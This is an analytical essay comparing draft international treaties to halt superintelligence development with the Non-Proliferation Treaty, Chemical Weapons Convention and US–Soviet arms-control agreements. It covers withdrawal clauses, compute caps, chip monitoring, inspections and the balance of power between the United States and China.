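North Korea has used the NPT's withdrawal clause twice. In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection after other countries' intelligence suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June after talks with the United States, one day before the three-month notice period ended. Under a deal the following year, it froze its plutonium programme.

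The deal collapsed at the end of 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003, it announced that its old notice period had resumed, with only one day left. Many governments doubted that this was legal, and the parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. Later that year, it said it had extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

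The withdrawal clause worked roughly as written, which is worrying. North Korea decided for itself that extraordinary events justified leaving, and it kept the reactor, the plutonium and the fuel rods. The rods are the closest parallel to AI chips in declared data centres. Once the government sent the inspectors home, they could do nothing, even though they knew exactly where the rods were.

After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the Security Council imposed sanctions with Resolution 1718. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty, though they admit that the sanctions didn't stop the programme. But the resolution relied on the Council's authority to sanction any country, whatever treaties it belongs to, so it isn't a precedent for Article XII, which would let individual governments act without the Council.

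The drafts lack a rule that the notice period for withdrawal starts again from zero after a suspension. A state could give notice under the November draft, suspend it after 11 months, and claim years later that it needed to wait only one more month. Adding such a rule would prevent this.

### Fifty-eight days

North Korea took three years and nine months to get from announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its first nuclear test. A state with plenty of AI chips could train a prohibited model much faster. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them doing useful work half the time would perform about 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second. They would pass 10^24 FLOP, the cap in both Miotti and Wasil's treaty and MIRI's, in about 2.8 hours. They would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, in about 58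 days.

That is a month less than the NPT's three-month notice period. In 16-bit arithmetic, the larger run would take 117 days, longer than the NPT's period but shorter than Miotti and Wasil's six months. At the two-month pace, a state that used the same chips throughout the notice period could complete about three runs in six months and six in a year.

A model the size of Grok 4, trained with 2025 methods, would not be a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much more computation one would take. A state that has given notice of withdrawal remains bound by the limits until the notice period ends, so training such a model during that time would be a violation. The calculation shows how little time other governments would have if a state ignored the rules, or if it left lawfully and kept its chips.

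Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, a government could leave on six months' notice and start a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP the day after its exit. The treaty does almost nothing to prevent this, because it neither limits a state's chips nor requires a departing state to give any up.

Scher and colleagues try to address the problem of withdrawal in advance. Article VI of their draft sets yearly limits on chip production and controls chipmaking equipment. Before approving a sale of equipment, the Council must weigh the risk that the buyer's country will withdraw.

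The production limits apply only to new chips, and the existing stock is large. A state with more than about 16,000 H100s could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under a year, and large data centres already hold many times that number. AI chips typically last only a few years, so strict production limits would eventually shrink the stock, but the agreement would be most vulnerable in its early years.

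For those years, the draft depends on the duty to hand over or disable the chips. It sets no timetable for this within the 12-month notice period, so a government could keep everything running until the last few weeks and then send the inspectors away. Operators should have to switch off the covered clusters on the day their government gives notice, with exceptions for hospitals and other essential services. The chips would then be idle, with inspectors watching them, during the year of notice.

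Scher and colleagues also list stronger measures that they left out of the draft:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters.
- Manufacturers could build in locks that need regular approval from several countries.
- Countries could keep important data centres on the territory of a third state, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner left.

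The locks look the most practical, but their effect depends on how much computing each approval allows. If each chip could perform 10^21 operations before it needed a new approval, 100,000 chips could still perform a total of 10^26 after the approvals stopped. Keeping the total within 10^24 would limit each approval to 10^19 operations per chip, which is less than three hours' work at full 16-bit speed. Every data centre in the world would then need several governments to renew its approvals many times a day.

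The handover works best when the country leaving is neither the United States nor China. The Council oversees the handover and decides by consensus, so if either of those two withdrew, it could object to any destination proposed for its chips until the day it left. After that, the other would be the Council's only member, and the draft has no rule for a single-member Council. Neither country would ship its chips to a place its rival had chosen.

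The clause is also unfair to a government that leaves because another has cheated. If the United States had convincing evidence of a secret Chinese project and China vetoed an inspection, the Americans could leave lawfully only by disabling their own chips while the Chinese project continued. They would be more likely to declare that China's breach had released them from the agreement, which international law allows if the breach is serious enough. The United States cited Russian violations when it left the missile treaty in 2019. The draft would be stronger with a separate procedure for this case, such as a short suspension in which both countries kept their largest data centres switched off until inspectors had visited the suspected site.

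## How closely each draft follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The drafts copy the NPT's withdrawal clause more exactly than any other part. They also contain phrases from its preamble, its article on the arms race and its rules for review conferences, but they include much less of the bargain behind it. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher describes that bargain as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while the rest of the world went without, with nuclear power as a sort of compensation.

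Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no draft reserves one for any state. That removes the NPT's main unfairness, which is that some states may keep weapons that others must forgo. It also means the drafts needed their own terms for what each country would give up and get. *A Narrow Path* has no articles to compare with the NPT's, so the table covers the other three proposals.

| Feature | NPT | Miotti and Wasil | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
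|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Danger of nuclear war, benefits of nuclear technology | Very close to the NPT's wording | None | Same order of ideas, mostly new wording |
| Core prohibition | Five states may not pass on nuclear weapons, and the rest may not acquire them | Nobody may develop, possess or use AI above the cap | No fixed ban, but a pause for models that fail audits | Nobody may develop superintelligence or train above the cap |
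| Classes of state | Two, divided by a date in 1967 | One | One | One set of limits, but the United States and China run the system |
| Inspections | The IAEA, an older and separate agency | An agency to be negotiated later | National safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | A technical body under the United States and China |
| Peaceful benefits | A right to nuclear energy and a duty to share technology | A promise to work on sharing benefits | AI that passes its audits stays legal | Supervised use of chips and existing models |
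| Disarmament | Negotiations in good faith | Negotiations on ending an arms race | None | None |
| Supplier controls | Nuclear exports only under safeguards | None | Monitoring of hardware sales | Tracking of AI chips, and joint American and Chinese approval for chipmaking equipment |
| Non-parties | May buy nuclear material under safeguards | No rule | No rule | Normally no advanced chips, and possible protective actions |

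The MIRI draft contains far more than the NPT, partly because the NPT is only one of several nuclear agreements. Scher and colleagues point out that separate agreements created the IAEA, limited the spread of weapons and cut American and Soviet arsenals. They expect governments to divide the AI rules between several agreements too. Dividing the rules might make each agreement easier to negotiate, but a training cap that took effect years before the chip rules would be very hard to enforce.

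### Borrowed wording

Miotti and Wasil list the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention among their sources, and their draft clearly borrows from the NPT. The NPT's preamble refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war", and theirs refers to catastrophic consequences "that would be visited upon all humankind" by an AI disaster. Both then call for "every effort to avert the danger" and for measures to safeguard security.

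Miotti and Wasil's Article IX borrows from Article VI of the NPT. Parties would negotiate in good faith on "effective measures relating to the cessation of" an AI arms race. The draft leaves out the NPT's "at an early date" and its reference to disarmament. Article VI is a strange clause to copy and weaken, since non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear states ignore it.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the MIRI draft's preamble on the NPT's. It follows the same order, from the danger to the need for action and then to the benefits, but mostly in different words. The clearest borrowed phrase is "Undertaking to cooperate in facilitating", which introduces IAEA safeguards in UNODA's text of the NPT and the verification of AI activities in the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft's promise of benefits is weaker. The NPT's preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear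 technology should be available to all parties, while the MIRI draft's only seeks "to preserve access" to the benefits of AI.

Both AI texts copy the NPT's instruction that review conferences should check whether parties are realising "the purposes of the Preamble and the provisions" of the treaty. The NPT's parties have never amended it, so these conferences are their main way to adapt it. Under MIRI's draft, the Council could amend the agreement without a conference, and countries outside the Council would attend mostly to listen.

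In its summary, MIRI describes Article I of its agreement as modelled on Article I of the NPT. Both articles open their treaties with the central commitment, but the NPT's binds only the five nuclear-weapon states and forbids them to hand over nuclear weapons or help others get them. MIRI's binds every party and forbids building superintelligence at all. That makes it closer to the NPT's Article II, in which the other states renounce nuclear weapons, and closer still to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which every party promises never to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons.

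### Who keeps an advantage

MIRI's draft divides models by date, which has a somewhat similar effect to the NPT's division of states by date. Models that predate the agreement stay legal however large they are, but nobody may train a new one above 10^24 FLOP.

American and Chinese companies own most of the large models. If the agreement took effect tomorrow, OpenAI could keep selling access to its strongest existing models, while a Japanese company with nothing comparable could not train a rival as long as the cap lasted. This advantage is much smaller than that of having a nuclear arsenal. Developers have released many large models for anyone to download, and people in other countries can pay to use the rest. But most of the strongest models cannot be downloaded, so their owners could raise prices or refuse customers without worrying that a new competitor might overtake them.

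Some governments would surely notice the parallel. India refused to join the NPT largely because it thought the treaty discriminated against states without nuclear weapons, and it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring the owners of exempt models to offer them to customers in every member country on equal terms. This would resemble the NPT's Article IV, which promises access to nuclear technology.

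The larger inequality in MIRI's draft is in who enforces the rules. Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states mainly enjoy an exemption. They keep their weapons and don't have to accept inspections, but the treaty gives them no power to approve a reactor in another country. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else, but their officials would approve other countries' training runs, interview foreign researchers and receive everything the technical body learned.

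The two powers would arguably give up the most, because their companies are the most likely to build superintelligence first. Even so, MIRI's arrangement could cause more daily resentment than the NPT's. A Japanese power company answers to its own regulator and to inspectors from an international agency, while a Japanese AI company would need signatures from two foreign governments whose own companies compete with it.

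MIRI's draft has no counterpart to the NPT's disarmament article. Such an article is less necessary because the cap would apply to the two powers from the first day. But they would keep their control of the Council, the lighter checks at sensitive sites and the advantage of their older models, and the draft contains no promise to reconsider any of these. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would go much further than the NPT on disarmament, because it bans possessing models above the cap and would force the leading companies to give up any they already had.

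### The inspectors, and a mistake about the Board of Governors

Scher and colleagues took more from the IAEA than from the NPT itself. They compare their monitoring of chips to IAEA safeguards, which let a country without nuclear weapons have nuclear material as long as inspectors can confirm that it is used peacefully. Under their draft, countries could keep their AI chips as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them for forbidden training.

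They use the agency's experience to argue that constant monitoring is practical. It oversees more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment. It also publishes guidance on designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect. Data centre owners could start designing for inspection now, since adding camera mounts and power meters during construction costs much less than installing them later.

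MIRI's draft also offers informants asylum and bans retaliation against them, because neither the NPT nor the safeguards rules protect an informant whose own government retaliates. But it protects confidential information less than the nuclear system does. The IAEA must protect the industrial secrets it learns, whereas MIRI's technical body would have to share all its information with two governments.

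The draft's commentary on Article III mistakenly says that the Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The NPT has no board. The Board of Governors belongs to the IAEA, as the commentary on Article IX states.

MIRI's Council is still a poor match for the IAEA's Board after this correction. The Board has 35 member countries and can decide by vote. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, and Russia and China voted against. MIRI's Council would start with two members and need both to agree, so China alone could have blocked a similar finding. The 15-member council in MIRI's September 2025 version was much more like the IAEA's Board.

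The NPT could also rely on an existing inspectorate, but no such body exists for AI. Governments could create one as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries signed that treaty in January 1993, and a preparatory commission recruited and trained inspectors before the treaty took effect in April 1997.

MIRI's November draft has no preparatory stage, although it would require governments to gather their chips within 120 days, monitored by international inspectors. Negotiators should add a preparatory stage and cap training during it.

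### Benefits, trade and countries outside

Article IV of the NPT gives states a right to peaceful nuclear energy, while MIRI's draft gives them permission to train AI below a cap, which the technical body can withdraw if it can't verify what the chips are doing. Permission is safer because a government could use a right to train below the cap to resist stricter limits as methods improved. Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its uranium enrichment, which brought it close to being able to make a bomb while it remained a party to the treaty.

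A country with no AI industry would get less from the AI drafts than from the NPT. Miotti and Wasil only ask states to work on sharing the benefits, and MIRI offers chips that members would still have to buy. The conditional treaty mostly leaves useful products alone. According to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, an online post supporting that treaty, it would not affect current AI or future systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling or finding medicines. That would reassure countries whose companies already make such systems, but it wouldn't help other countries get them.

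MIRI makes up for some of this by punishing countries that stay out. Under the NPT, a party may sell nuclear material to a non-party if the material comes under safeguards. Many suppliers later adopted a stricter rule through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but in 2008 the group made an exception for India, which has since bought uranium abroad without joining the NPT. MIRI's draft is stricter and would normally deny non-parties AI chips and the equipment to make them.

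The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent than the Non-Proliferation Treaty for restricting trade with non-members, because it bans trade in certain chemicals with them. Scher and colleagues also cite CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries restricted exports, including semiconductors, to the communist bloc. CoCom restricted sales to China, whereas under their draft China would help decide who could buy.

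The NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries get nuclear weapons, but it doesn't require anyone to stop a country that is building them without help. Scher and colleagues think this isn't enough for superintelligence, because a breakout by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Their draft would therefore require parties to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to prevent one in countries outside the agreement.

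The words "or not impede" let a small country avoid taking part in sanctions or air strikes, but they could still restrict it considerably. If the United States decided to bomb a data centre in a non-party country, a neighbouring member that refused to let American planes cross its territory might be impeding a reasonable measure. So might a member that sold air defences to the country with the data centre. Governments would want a clear list of what they had agreed not to do.

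If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, the agreement has to cover every country. The same reasoning makes the American and Chinese vetoes hard to accept, because they would let the two states most likely to build superintelligence block any inspection of themselves. The NPT could exempt five states because its purpose was to keep the number of nuclear powers small, but an agreement that must prevent every failure should be strictest with the states most able to cause one.

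### Where other treaties are closer models

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model than the NPT for a ban that applies equally to every country. It is also better suited to private industry, because companies use many of the chemicals it controls to make ordinary products. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply, and would need a similar law for AI companies.

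Unlike the AI drafts, the Convention regulates chemicals mostly by purpose, so a company may use an ingredient of a nerve agent to make something harmless, in suitable amounts. MIRI's draft regulates training runs by size and presumes a dangerous purpose if a run is too large. This makes cheating easier to prove, but it treats a medical model and a reckless attempt at superintelligence alike unless officials have granted an exemption.

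MIRI relies heavily for verification on the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side checked the other's compliance without an international agency. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes X-ray it. START I banned intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier, and MIRI would similarly keep AI chips apart from other computers. Under START I, the two countries also gave each other nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights and the equipment needed to read it.

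Scher and colleagues compare this exchange of missile data to inspectors' access to AI systems. It is probably the most useful of these precedents, because it shows that rivals will share sensitive technical information if both have to. Watching the gates would work less well for AI, because a van can carry enough H100s to matter and weighing a lorry does not reveal what a data centre has been computing. These treaties also covered only the two countries that negotiated them, so neither Washington nor Moscow gained the power to inspect missile factories in France.

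The test ban treaties are the closest precedent for a compute cap. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons underground, which Scher and colleagues think at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads. A numerical limit avoids arguments about what counts as a dangerous weapon, but it can cause arguments about measurement. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, based on seismic readings that many seismologists interpreted differently. Inspectors present during a training run could count its FLOP more accurately than seismologists could estimate the size of a test, but estimates of a run at a hidden site would cause similar disputes.

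The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of restricting only what governments can check, to support starting with large data centres and adding smaller ones later. But both superpowers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Companies under a compute cap would have the same incentive to shift to small training runs, which is partly why MIRI also wants to ban some research.

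None of these treaties stopped a technology before it existed. As a precedent for that, Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which banned weapons designed to blind people permanently before armies had used them much. The Protocol forbids using or transferring the lasers but not testing them, whereas the AI agreement also has to prevent people from building a superintelligence by accident. The precedent is also weak because armies could easily do without blinding lasers, while many governments and companies expect superintelligence to bring enormous wealth and power.

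### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some researchers think climate change is a better guide than nuclear weapons. Scholefield and colleagues cite Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and Huw Roberts and others, who wrote in 2024 that a single AI treaty was unlikely in the near future. They describe how climate policy works through overlapping treaties, scientific panels, UN agencies, small groups of countries and business coalitions, and expect AI governance to develop similarly. The framework convention that Villalobos and Maas prefer would also resemble the UN climate convention.

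The climate comparison is a poor guide to a halt on superintelligence. Emissions cuts by only half the world still limit warming, but countries that stay out of a halt can still build superintelligence, and may gain customers and researchers by staying out. The comparison does suit AI policy as a whole, since no single agency could handle copyright, unemployment and cyberattacks.

Another objection is that AI, unlike a bomb, is software. MIRI concedes that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes", which is why it would control the chips. This works as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from year to year. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that might be enough to make one. If that figure fell threefold a year, as the computation needed for an AI model does on one estimate,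 it would be about 33 grams after five years, and the IAEA would have to change its whole system of accounting.

Nuclear material also leaves traces, so inspectors can wipe a wall and find particles of enriched uranium long after a government has removed the equipment. But a chip that ran a forbidden training run last month looks exactly like one that served a chatbot. The evidence is in the computer's records and the model itself, and a competent government could erase the records and move the model. Even DeepSeek-V3 would fit on a single disk drive at one byte per parameter. Monitoring chips can prevent someone from training a forbidden model, but it can do little about a model that somebody has already copied.

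Scher and colleagues write that the nuclear precedent shows governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work for AI. They say their reasons for expecting success are mostly specific to AI. In his talk, Scher says he wants people to see that governments have done similar things before, not to conclude that the proposal is normal and everything will be fine.

This reply is fair, but the precedents support MIRI's draft less than their number suggests. A dozen treaties each support one part of the draft, and no treaty has combined those parts. Governments have limited weapons, inspected factories, restricted exports and kept some research secret, but they have never done all of this at once to civilian companies during a boom.

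### The nearest relative of each draft

Miotti and Wasil's treaty is the closest to the NPT in its language, but in substance it is more like the Chemical Weapons Convention because its ban on development and possession applies equally to all parties. It lacks the inspectors and export rules that both older treaties depend on, so it has the NPT's weak promises to negotiate without the system that made the rest of the NPT enforceable.

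*A Narrow Path* is further from the NPT than any of the treaty texts, because it relies on national licences and a joint international project, GUARD. Among nuclear proposals, it most resembles the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have used a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. GUARD and MAGIC might have a better chance of being accepted, because no government has a superintelligence to surrender, but the leading country would still have to agree to hand its advantage to an organisation it didn't control.

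The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has little in common with the NPT. Its audits, its attention to safety culture and its early comparison with reactor accidents come from nuclear safety, a separate field from weapons control. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is a much closer match. Under it, each country regulates its own reactors through a body separate from those that promote nuclear power, and governments review each other's reports every few years. No international inspector can order a reactor to close. The conditional treaty would be stricter because it requires a pause when a model fails, but it would have the same weakness if a national institute were too lenient.

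MIRI's November draft follows the IAEA's methods closely and goes beyond the NPT on exports and on countries that don't join. Its governance is very different, and most resembles an American-Soviet arms treaty that the two sides have extended to the rest of the world, with themselves in charge. The September version was more like the Chemical Weapons Convention, and smaller countries would probably find it easier to recognise as a treaty between equals.
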